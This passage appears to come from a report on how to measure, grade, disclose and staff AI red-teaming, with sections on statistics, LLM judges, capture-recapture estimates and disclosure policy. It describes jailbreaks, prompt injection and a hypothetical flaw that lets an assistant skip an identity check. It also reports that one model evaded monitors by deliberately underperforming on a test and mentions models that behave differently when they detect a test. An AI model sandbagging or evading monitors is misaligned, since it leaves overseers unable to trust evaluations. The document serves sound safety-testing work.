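Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts to find out whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5. If the choice is instead between 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate, because the developer would have expected about five failures at 1%. The failure still proves that the flaw exists, and the flaw may need fixing.

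Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence about which kind it tested, however high its success rate.

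### Why human attackers break the rule of three

The rule of three requires independent attempts, but red-teamers adapt each attempt to the last answer and drop ideas that seem hopeless. A team's 300 attempts might be 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

The probability of success also changes during an exercise, because one discovery can improve every later attempt. In the competition, successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants found attacks that worked across many scenarios. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The published 95% interval for agents that use tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is roughly as narrow as a formula for independent attempts would give, and a different group of very active participants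 could easily have produced a rate outside it.

The model can also make test results dependent on one another. If it recognises that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously, hundreds of clean results may all reflect that caution. Kaur notes that extra prompts can't correct for this. The rule of three is therefore best kept for automated tests that draw prompts at random from a defined set. For human testing, the number of distinct ideas and the hours spent on each are more informative than an upper bound on the failure rate.

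### Severity

A success rate also gives every success the same weight. A chatbot that is rude to one customer in five has a far higher failure rate than one that reveals a stranger's medical history once in a thousand conversations, but most people would fix the second one first. Graders therefore judge severity separately, usually on a short scale such as low, medium and high. They can consider how bad the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

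Grading likelihood separately from harm helps keep ratings consistent. Otherwise, one grader may mark a disastrous but difficult attack "high" for its effects, while another marks it "low" because few people could carry it out. Conventional software security has a dedicated standard for likelihood, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes as an estimate of whether attackers will exploit a flaw in practice.

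Severity grades rank findings, but the step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from medium to high. An average grade therefore means little, and it can hide one serious finding among many trivial ones. Reporting the number of findings at each level avoids these problems. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reporting the distribution of severity along with how often testers can reproduce each failure and how many reported failures turn out to be false.

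Some numerical scores can be mistaken for severity grades. The competition used a language model to score agents' replies from 0 to 10, mainly on how well the replies hid the attack, with a pass mark of 7. An agent could score 10 while hiding something trivial. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

### Human and automated graders

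A simple program is often the best grader when success is a definite event. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as sending a particular file. Deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgement, and human graders are slow and expensive when there are thousands of answers, so many teams use a language model as the judge.

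A judge's errors change the success rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although the two are equally safe.

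Errors matter even more when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the apparent successes are false. This is a good reason for people to check every apparent success when there are few, along with a random sample of the apparent failures.

These errors vary between models in practice. Chouldechova's team cites a case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Studies should therefore report a judge's accuracy for each model. The definition of success also affects the success rate. Kaur points out that a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers raises the rate without any change in the model.

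Human graders make mistakes too, so the usual check is to have two or more of them grade the same cases. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading when most cases get the same grade. In *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, two people rated an AI system's analysis of 50 screenshots and gave identical ratings in 48 cases. But 48 of the final ratings were the top score, so two people who gave nearly every case the top score without looking would also have agreed most of the time.

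Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two graders each give the top mark to a random 96% of cases and the same lower mark to the rest, they will agree about 92% of the time. An observed agreement of 96% then gives a kappa of only about 0.48. Red-teaming often produces lopsided results like these because most attacks fail.

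High agreement between graders doesn't prove that the grades are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistakes. Low agreement may come from vague instructions, which the organisers can rewrite. It may also reflect a real dispute, for example over whether a joke is hateful. In that case, publishing the range of grades is more honest than making the graders settle on one.

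### Estimating what two teams missed

Suppose a developer's own staff find 40 flaws in a system and an outside team finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct flaws. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many both teams missed.

The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here, the outsiders found 12 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or 30%. If they also found about 30% of the flaws the insiders missed, their 30 findings should be about 30% of the total. That gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 flaws, of which 42 remain undiscovered.

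The estimate is rough because the counts are small. A common correction for small counts lowers it to 97, and the standard variance formula gives a 95% interval from about 65 to 129. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval instead of a single figure for this reason.

The teams may not have searched independently, which is a bigger problem that the interval doesn't account for. In the table, their totals stay at 40 and 30 and only the overlap changes.

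| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 4 | 300 | 66 | 234 |

Teams that use the same tools or read the same research tend to find the same flaws, and the extra overlap makes the estimate of the total too low. The same thing happens when some flaws are easier to find than others, even if the teams never communicate. For example, if a system has 30 easy flaws and 70 hard ones, and two teams each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each team finds 31 flaws, with about 20 in common. The estimate is then only 48, less than half the real number.

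Separate search areas have the opposite effect. If insiders concentrate on the billing software and outsiders on the chat window, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. Using different tools can also reduce the overlap. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), an AI agent found all the database-injection flaws on a conventional scanner's list but none of the insecure-connection flaws. If neither team tests an area, such as voice input, its flaws don't enter the calculation.

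Someone must also decide when two findings are the same flaw. If the teams count every successful prompt separately, their findings will barely overlap, but if they group prompts into broad classes, nearly everything will match. False findings rarely match anything, so they inflate the estimate. AI testers make this harder because their reports change from run to run. Snyk (2026), the security company behind the benchmark, examined 161 reported bugs that weren't on the scanner's list and found that 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs.

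You can't tell from a capture-recapture estimate alone that one of its assumptions has failed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) applied the method to three incomplete logs of an AI agent's activity, where he knew the true number of actions. When the simulated losses fitted the assumptions, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. He then made two logs lose somewhat more of the actions that the third couldn't record. The share fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider.

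Software engineers have tested the method on people looking for mistakes in documents. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates this use to 1992. Early users applied the method to 13 reviews but didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a better test. Professionals at a NASA centre read eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people worked separately on each version. The researchers grouped these readers into imaginary teams of different sizes, combined their lists of defects, and compared each estimate of the total number of defects with the true number.

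The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20% and no wildly wrong estimates. With three inspectors, one of the better versions was still typically 27% too low. Briand's team recommends at least four inspectors and a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues found that most later evaluations favoured the same model. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they reduced with a correction based on past experience.

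These results suggest caution when comparing one internal team with one external team, because that comparison has only two lists. A team is different from a single inspector, though, and an organisation that records who found each flaw can treat each tester's findings as a separate list. But red-teamers often collaborate and specialise, unlike the NASA inspectors, and their target may change between exercises. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the method for ordinary software, in which a security team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed until a second team has searched the same code. A developer could do this before release, but leaving a serious flaw open in a product that people already use would be hard to justify.

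The usual direction of the error affects how a developer should use the estimate. If two teams with similar methods appear to have missed only four flaws, that is weak evidence that they can stop looking. An estimate of 42 missed flaws is a stronger reason to continue, provided that the teams searched the same parts of the system.

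## Who gets to see the results

Few people need the full record of a red-teaming exercise, and parts of it could help an attacker. The question bank by Feffer and colleagues covers who will have access to the reports, when and why, and what justifies withholding or delaying any details. The answers depend on what each reader needs to do with the results.

### What each audience needs

Developers fixing a flaw need the most detail: the exact conversation, the version and settings, the system's logs and the tester's reasons for the severity grade. In the online shop's case, the refund software's log showed that order pages were slow to list refunds. With only a summary, a payments team might have spent weeks rewriting the assistant's instructions instead. Developers usually don't need the testers' names or real customers' details.

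They also need the findings early, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With its biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request, and released the model on November 17. SecureBio published the report on December 2, 33 days after telling OpenAI about the problem.

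A business that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, what harms they looked for and what they left untested. It rarely needs working attacks. In SecureBio's tests, every version with full production safeguards refused the screening requests throughout, so an ordinary customer had little to worry about. But SecureBio notes that a developer may disable the filters for trusted users, and the product would then depend on the model's own refusals. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that businesses may skip their own red-teaming because they trust the underlying model. A public report that doesn't say which safeguards were on or what went untested gives those businesses no reason to reconsider.

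When testers find a flaw in one company's model, other developers may unknowingly have the same flaw in theirs. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on all the others too. Other developers need enough detail to reproduce an attack on their own systems, but not the company's customer data or standing instructions. The company may not want to tell them anything, since they are often its competitors.

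A regulator has to judge whether a company tested properly and acted on what it found. It needs the threshold for acceptable risk and the date the company set it, the serious findings, the fixes and retests, and any disagreement about severity. It usually doesn't need a working copy of each attack, but it should be able to ask for the full record, because the company could leave its worst result out of a summary.

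The public may not know what officials look for either. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the US government isn't publishing the framework it will use to review leading models before release. Only the participating companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, will see the details.

Members of the public need to know who did the testing, how many serious failures the testers found, how many remain and which areas nobody tested. They don't need most of the technical detail. Journalists and academics need somewhat more of it, such as the number of attempts and the definition of success, to check a company's figures.

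### What each reason for secrecy justifies

An organisation can have good reasons to keep part of a record private. But if it could remove the sensitive detail and still report the kind, number and severity of the failures, those reasons justify redacting the detail, not hiding the result.

The most serious concern about publishing results is that they could help attackers. A prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard is dangerous to publish while the flaw is open, and may stay dangerous after the fix if other models share the flaw. Feffer's team suggests that this fear explains some of the reluctance to share results on models the public can already use. But an attacker gains little from learning that testers got a chatbot to reveal personal data in 12 of 500 attempts. Occasionally, even naming the type of failure reveals too much, for instance when it points to one badly protected component.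 The organisation should then delay publishing the finding until it has a fix.

Private data justifies a smaller redaction. If testers get a system to reveal a stranger's medical history, their logs will contain it. The organisers should delete it from any copy they share, but they can still report that the leak happened and how often. Similarly, a company may reasonably keep the design of its filters as a trade secret, but an attack success rate doesn't reveal that design.

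Legal exposure is harder to deal with because the result itself creates the risk. A report showing that a company knew of a serious flaw before release could become evidence in a lawsuit. The worse the flaw, the more the company's lawyers will want to withhold the whole finding, so withholding results for legal reasons would hide what customers and regulators most need to know. A company in the middle of a lawsuit may have grounds to delay publication, but it has no good reason to keep the finding from the engineers who must fix the flaw.

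Embarrassment does not justify withholding results, though an organisation can easily present it as one of the other reasons. Developers do sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports among its main points that the company saw regressions in the new models' resistance to attempts to get round their refusals, and adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly. Readers can learn about the problem from OpenAI's statement without seeing any of the attacks.

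Feffer and colleagues mention a more practical concern, that the complete data could overwhelm readers. This is a good reason to write a summary, but the organisers can still release the data for anyone who wants to check it.

### Whether to publish counts of flaws

HackerOne (2024), which sells testing by outside hackers, accepted in comments to NIST that most AI red-teaming stays private because safety issues are sensitive. But it encouraged organisations to publish statistics on the flaws they find and fix, so that others could see which threats are common and which remedies work. The company would probably benefit from more attention to flaws. Still, the statistics it wants would tell an attacker very little.

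The opposing view is that many AI flaws don't need to be published. A company that finds a flaw in software running on its customers' computers has to tell them to install an update. But a developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers without customers doing anything, and an announcement might mostly inform attackers.

This argument is reasonable when a developer has fully repaired a flaw on its own servers. It doesn't work when other companies' models have the same flaw, or for models that people have downloaded, since developers can't fix vulnerabilities in open-source models after release, as Sinha and colleagues point out. It is also an argument against describing individual flaws, which HackerOne's proposal doesn't require.

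The number of flaws alone can mislead. Suppose one developer reports 40 flaws and another reports four. The first may have a worse model, or may have looked much harder. If customers punish it for the higher number, it will have a reason to test less next time, or to group several flaws under one heading.

The statistics should therefore include the testers' effort, the severity of the flaws and the share that passed a retest. Suppose the developer with 40 flaws spent 2,000 hours looking, and the other spent 20. The first then needed an average of 50 hours to find each flaw, compared with five for the second. If the teams were equally skilled and the flaws equally serious, the developer with the longer list probably has the safer product.

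### What developers disclose in practice

Feffer's team examined six red-teaming exercises on models from 2023 or earlier, and all six found problematic behaviour. Organisers published examples from three of them, but only Anthropic released the full set of attacks, from its crowdsourced exercise. In the other three, the target was already public or the work concerned national security, and the organisers considered the details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic was piloting a process, still under development, for sharing such findings with selected outsiders.

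None of the organisers published the full cost, which Feffer and colleagues consider relatively safe to release, certainly compared with examples of harmful behaviour. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release, and without a price, a university or charity can't tell whether it could afford similar work. Organisers also often withheld details of their fixes when the model was public, which made it hard to judge whether they had dealt with the risks. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

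OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, is a more recent example. The table compares its account of attacks on the model with the main entries in the question bank. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's trained refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those the model should follow, and is "indirect" when hidden in outside material.

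| Question bank entry | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|
| Target and version | GPT-6 Astra; scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models |
| Safeguards during testing | Jailbreak tests on the model alone, without production filters |
| Threat model | People seeking harmful help with biology, violence or cyberattacks; hostile instructions from users or outside material |
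| Criteria for success | Share of attacks refused, with 95% confidence intervals; in repeated attacks, no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts |
| Testers | Mainly automated attackers; the security company Gray Swan for some prompt-injection tests |
| Instructions | A summary of a few words: the attackers had to jailbreak past GPT models |
| Results | Among others, resistance to indirect prompt injection up from 96.23% to 99.79% |
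| Fixes | Training against automated attackers; monitoring whenever the model uses tools; stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk |
| Retests | Repeats of earlier jailbreaks; new rounds of automated attacks |

A business choosing a model can learn a lot from this. The jailbreak scores are for the model alone, so a product with filters should be harder to attack. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data, so the model is less likely to have done well only because it had seen similar attacks. The test for repeated attacks is strict, since one unsafe answer counts as a failure however many attacks the model resisted. OpenAI also includes separate sections on outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

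Some entries summarize the instructions in a few words, which is inadequate because the exact wording can greatly affect success rates. Attackers wrote the fixed prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in any comparison with Astra. OpenAI warns readers that the earlier models' lower scores were expected for this reason. It also mentions the "significant compute cost" of its new monitoring but gives no figure.

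The results include some that reflect badly on the model. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. A company that published only attack success rates would have left out these findings.

The card has also changed since it was published. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected some scores on health questions because it had misconfigured the original test, and had removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. A change log lists these edits, but anyone quoting a figure from the card should still give the date of the version they used.

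### The US report that nobody published

Government testers can withhold results too. In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The event was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and the results never became public.

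Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work at Humane Intelligence, describe the design in their 2025 paper. Four organisations submitted models or applications for testing, with abilities such as generating video and answering questions about documents. An earlier online exercise had enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose testers from its 30 highest scorers, which doesn't quite match The Decoder's figure of about 40. The testers worked in two teams and tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge how useful NIST's own guidance on generative AI was as a red-teaming framework.

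The paper contains no count of the failures and refers to the organiser's partner only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". It treats the Arlington event as separate from the ARIA pilot, the earlier online exercise.

A participant in what appears to be the same exercise wrote about it in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website. The testers had written a report on the vulnerabilities they found and how they exploited them, but it never came out. The participant notes that this was in January 2025, when the US administration changed, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The Decoder also gives political pressure as the reported reason. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. WIRED ran a story about the work in August 2025.

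Whatever the motive, none of the usual reasons for secrecy applies to the whole report. One of the exercise's two aims was to assess NIST's guidance, and comments on a government document would have helped attackers very little. The organisers could also have published the number of failures in each of the six categories without naming the products. Readers can judge little about the danger from the figure of 139 alone, because it comes without severity grades or the number of attempts. Developers who weren't involved lost a chance to check their own systems for the same failures.

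Public bodies have released similar work. NIST (2025) published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, and CAISI published insights from the Gray Swan competition. Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with Singapore's government in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy's team reports that the exercise produced useful data for building new benchmarks.

### Coordinated disclosure

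In coordinated disclosure, an established practice among security researchers, the person who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets time to prepare a fix, and the details are made public afterwards. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that AI needs something similar. Researchers often don't know what to report, when, or to whom, so many report nothing, and others tell one developer while other developers remain unaware.

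Their article summarises a 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper proposes a standard flaw report, better reporting channels at each developer and a central body to pass reports on. The flaw report is much shorter than a full red-teaming record. It includes:

- the system involved and the relevant times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
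- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is.

Some of the fields fill in automatically. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the reporter should also estimate how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer.

Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses when patients word a question in a certain way. She doesn't know which model it runs on or which other products use that model. Under the proposal, she would send one flaw report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to the chatbot's supplier, the model's developer and any other developers whose systems might have the same flaw. Each could then reproduce the problem and fix its own part.

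Finding all the recipients would be difficult. As Longpre and Appel point out, companies often build models into products without telling the public, so nobody has a complete list. If the centre told too few companies, some products would stay vulnerable, but every extra recipient would make a leak more likely. The recipients would also need to agree on a publication date, because one company's announcement could expose the others' unrepaired systems. The centre would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

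Many developers offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which researchers can report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes them. They also want developers who pay rewards for reports of security flaws to consider rewarding reports of other safety problems, and to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

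Some of the infrastructure exists. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence provide reporting platforms, and the design of the flaw report draws on public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Testers invited by developers also have AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent assessments, and SecureBio reviewed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against it. But publishing a good assessment doesn't ensure that every developer whose system has a flaw learns about it. Longpre and Appel want the centre to do that.

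Sinha and colleagues want AI and conventional red teams to merge. They oppose a separate centre for AI flaws and would instead expand the existing system for software vulnerabilities. This seems right for the email assistant that leaked company data, because the fix might involve both the model and the software around it. If AI and software flaws went to different centres, each might see only part of the problem.

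Their argument is weaker for reports of biased answers or bad medical advice, which security staff may not know how to assess. HackerOne works mainly in conventional security, but it recommends that companies handle such reports through a separate process because they require different skills. A single centre could receive both kinds of report if it had the right staff for each.

A publication deadline makes sense if the developer can repair the flaw by then, but any system would also have to deal with AI flaws that can't be fully fixed, however much time developers get. Sinha's team expects these to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more organisations. They compare them to Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that manufacturers can't fully remove. The industry blocks particular exploits where it can and adds safeguards that make attacks harder. A disclosure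 centre could treat AI flaws similarly, describing the general class publicly and withholding each specific exploit until developers had blocked it.

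## Why a developer may prefer its own staff

Much of the public argument for in-house red-teaming comes from a consultation that NIST ran over the winter of 2023–24 to help it write the AI red-teaming guidelines required by the 2023 executive order. NIST (2023) asked what internal and external reviews of red-teaming were needed at each stage of a system's life, who should be on the team, and whether small organisations could afford it. It also asked how developers could share information with outside testers while protecting their intellectual property. NIST lists about 240 responses, including many from technology companies and their trade associations.

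### What the industry told NIST

BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, made "promoting internal red teaming for high-risk AI systems" one of its five main recommendations. It reasoned that red-teaming can involve confidential or proprietary information, so policies should acknowledge that an organisation can do it internally. This is a reason to allow internal testing, but BSA didn't argue that employees find more flaws than outsiders do.

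BSA also mentioned cost, but as a reason to reserve red-teaming for systems that pose significant risks. Its examples of high-risk systems include those that determine who gets a job, a loan or medical care. A better argument for internal testers comes from its discussion of impact assessments (reviews of the harm a system might do), where BSA pointed out that developers are well placed to know a system's training data, limitations and intended use. It conceded that they don't see how other companies actually use the system.

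Under BSA's proposal, regulators could ask for the impact assessment during an investigation, and developers would tell business customers about a system's capabilities, known limitations and intended use, but BSA proposed no red-teaming record for anyone outside the company. In a follow-up that May, BSA (2024) asked NIST to acknowledge the privacy problems of keeping documentation for a long time and to revise its advice on independent audits. The privacy concern is reasonable, but a company could follow all of BSA's advice and still have nothing to show a regulator who asked how its testers had tried to break a hiring system.

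Google was more cautious about outsiders. According to Feffer and colleagues, who analysed the responses, it wanted external red-teaming required or recommended only where "necessary and technologically feasible", and didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Intel suggested starting with technical AI experts and professional red-teamers, then adding specialists in other fields as needed, to control costs and priorities. Experts in either group could work inside or outside the company.

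ITI (2024), another technology trade association, said there was not yet a "mature cadre of AI red-teamers to conduct external testing". It added that companies couldn't simply assign the work to their cybersecurity teams, and suggested using employees from outside the development team.

Civil society groups mostly disagreed. Mozilla asked for independent red-teaming, and IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommends that outside testers have the access, independence, expertise and resources they need.

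### Which of these reasons still hold

ITI's reason has weakened the most over time. Government institutes and specialist companies now test leading models, and hundreds of people took part in the Gray Swan competition. Some expertise is still scarce. Microsoft (2024) told NIST that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons requires both rare, highly compartmentalised knowledge and red-teaming experience, and that few people have both. But most developers don't employ such people either, so this shortage is a reason to work with outsiders.

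The cost argument depends on the size of the company. Microsoft put the price of a typical exercise led by third-party experts at $25,000 to $75,000 in early 2024. A small firm may well struggle to pay that, but the cost would be negligible for a company that trains leading models. Internal testing also costs money in staff time, although the company may not receive a separate bill for it.

Automated tools have made internal testing cheaper for smaller firms. *Red teaming*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes such tools. OpenAI requires customers to submit only code and other assets they own or have permission to test, so an outside researcher without permission can't use the tools on somebody else's product.

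Confidentiality is still a good reason to limit who can copy a model or read its training data. It is a weaker reason to keep outsiders from testing, because most red-teaming requires neither kind of access. Microsoft told NIST that its own red-teamers typically approach a system as an ordinary user or attacker would. Outside testing is also now largely feasible for the largest developers, as SecureBio's pre-release work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

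### What employees know

The best argument for internal testers is that they know the system, which helps them decide where to look and whether what they see is a fault.

An employee who knows the intended use can tell a fault from designed behaviour. If a bank's assistant refuses to discuss mortgages, an outsider may report a malfunction, while an employee knows that the bank's lawyers asked for the refusal. Employees also know which assumptions the design depends on, so they know where its edge conditions are. Salesforce gives the example of a passenger who moves into the driver's seat while a self-driving car is in motion. The car could detect this with a weight sensor in the seat. An engineer who knew about the sensor might also test what happens when someone puts a heavy suitcase there.

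A list of earlier failures is useful because a slightly different attack may get past a fix. Recent changes are also worth testing because the new parts haven't been used for long and may break something an older part relied on.

Suppose a system has 200 combinations of features, one of which has a serious flaw, and a team has time to test 40. A team that chooses at random has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If employees can narrow the search to 50 combinations that include the flaw, their chance is 80%. If there is only a 70% chance that the 50 include it, their overall chance is 56%, still nearly three times the random team's. They would do worse than the random team only if their shortlist included the flaw less than a quarter of the time. But even with unlimited time, they can't exceed 70% unless they also test combinations they ruled out.

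### A flaw that knowledge finds

A hypothetical travel insurer has an assistant that answers questions about policies and can change a customer's postal address. It is supposed to confirm the customer's identity before making a change. Last year it sometimes skipped this step, so engineers made it look back through the conversation for the result of the identity check before changing anything. Last month, a different team cut costs by having the software replace the older part of any long conversation with a short summary.

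An employee who knows about both changes wonders whether the summary always includes the result of the identity check. She fails the check on purpose, asks about luggage until the software has summarised the start of the conversation, and then asks to change the address. The summary mentions the check but not that she failed it, and the assistant changes the address.

An outside team with a week and an ordinary chat window would probably miss this. The check works every time in short conversations, and customers can't see when the software starts using a summary. If the outsiders held 300 conversations and 2% were long enough, only six could have exposed the flaw. Even then, the tester would have had to fail the check early in the conversation and ask for a new address late in it.

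### A flaw that knowledge hides

The insurer also has an emergency line for customers who fall ill abroad. The assistant asks for a policy number before giving out the emergency number, because the company wants to keep people who aren't customers off the line. During testing, an employee plays a customer with chest pains who has lost her documents. The assistant asks for her policy number four times and never gives her the emergency number. The employee marks the test as a pass because the assistant did what its designers intended.

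Someone who had never seen the design would probably have reported this conversation as dangerous immediately. The employee overlooked the fault because he knew the intended behaviour, although that knowledge would normally help him recognise one. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that management, legal and risk staff can help challenge the assumptions behind a design.

A developer can find people with a fresh perspective among its own staff. Partnership on AI's *Use Case*, a working draft on assessing risks and failures, suggests inviting people unfamiliar with a project, including people from other teams in the same organisation. Someone from the insurer's accounts department might have asked why a sick customer needed a policy number. But an employee from another department may still share assumptions common throughout the company, such as that every caller speaks English.

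The developer of a general-purpose model and the organizations that use it also know different things, so neither can replace the other in testing. The developer may know the model's training and past failures in detail but have little idea how a hospital's staff will word their questions. The hospital's own employees know that, and they count as internal testers of the hospital's system.

### Earlier access and faster repairs

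Employees can begin testing before a model is finished. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* recommends red-teaming throughout development. This is easier for employees because they already have access to the developer's systems and can test successive versions within days of each other. If they trace a flaw to the training data early enough, the developer can change the data. After training, the developer may only be able to add a filter.

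Employees can also study a model's internals, its training data and the logs of the software around it. An outsider can show that the insurer's assistant changed an address without a valid identity check, but only someone who can read the summary will know why. If the employee who found the flaw sits near the engineer who wrote the summarising software, they might fix it the same afternoon.

Secrecy is another advantage while a flaw is open or a product is unannounced, because fewer people can leak the news.

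A good arrangement with outside testers, like SecureBio's with OpenAI, can reduce most of these differences. Giving them the same continuous view of training that staff have would be much harder, since a developer may make many versions of a model that it never intends to release.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of an internal red team at Microsoft, which had tested over 100 generative AI products, from models to finished applications, in more than 80 operations. The red team looks for risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

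The team describes each finding under five headings. The table applies them to the travel insurer's address flaw.

| Heading | Meaning | Travel insurer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | Assistant that can change addresses |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A stranger who wants a customer's post |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | How the testers attack | A long conversation after a failed identity check |
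| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | A summary that omits the failed check |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The customer's letters go to the stranger |

The actor may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the scheme would also fit the customer with chest pains. This makes it more useful for AI than a security form that assumes an attacker.

The first of the paper's eight lessons, to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, supports the knowledge argument. The same model creates different risks when it helps someone write fiction than when it summarises patients' records. Another lesson weakens the argument from special access, because attackers can often break a system with simple methods that require no calculation based on the model's internals. An outsider with only a chat window may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than a developer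 would expect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the lessons with five cases. In four, they tested whether an image-reading model would produce hazardous content, whether a language model could help automate scams, how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, and whether an image generator showed gender bias. The fifth was a conventional security weakness caused by an outdated component in a video-processing product. Testing the model alone would not have found it. An employee with an accurate list of the product's components could have spotted it quickly, although a skilled outsider might have found it too.

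Two lessons are that automation lets a team cover more of the possible risks, and that people still have to supply expert knowledge, cultural understanding and emotional judgement. For example, a script can send a chatbot a thousand simulated messages from a distressed user, but somebody has to decide whether the replies would make things worse. An internal team may not include anyone qualified to judge that, and Microsoft told NIST that its red teams regularly use experts from both inside and outside the company.

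The other lessons are that red-teaming is different from safety benchmarking, that harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure, that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and that the work is never complete. The last lesson is a reason to use a permanent team, which can attack a product, wait for the fix and attack it again, whereas a contractor's involvement often ends with the report.

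The paper is good evidence that an internal team can test broadly and find very different kinds of problems. It doesn't show whether outsiders would have found more, because the team didn't compare its results with those of an external team testing the same products.

### Automated red-teaming inside a laboratory

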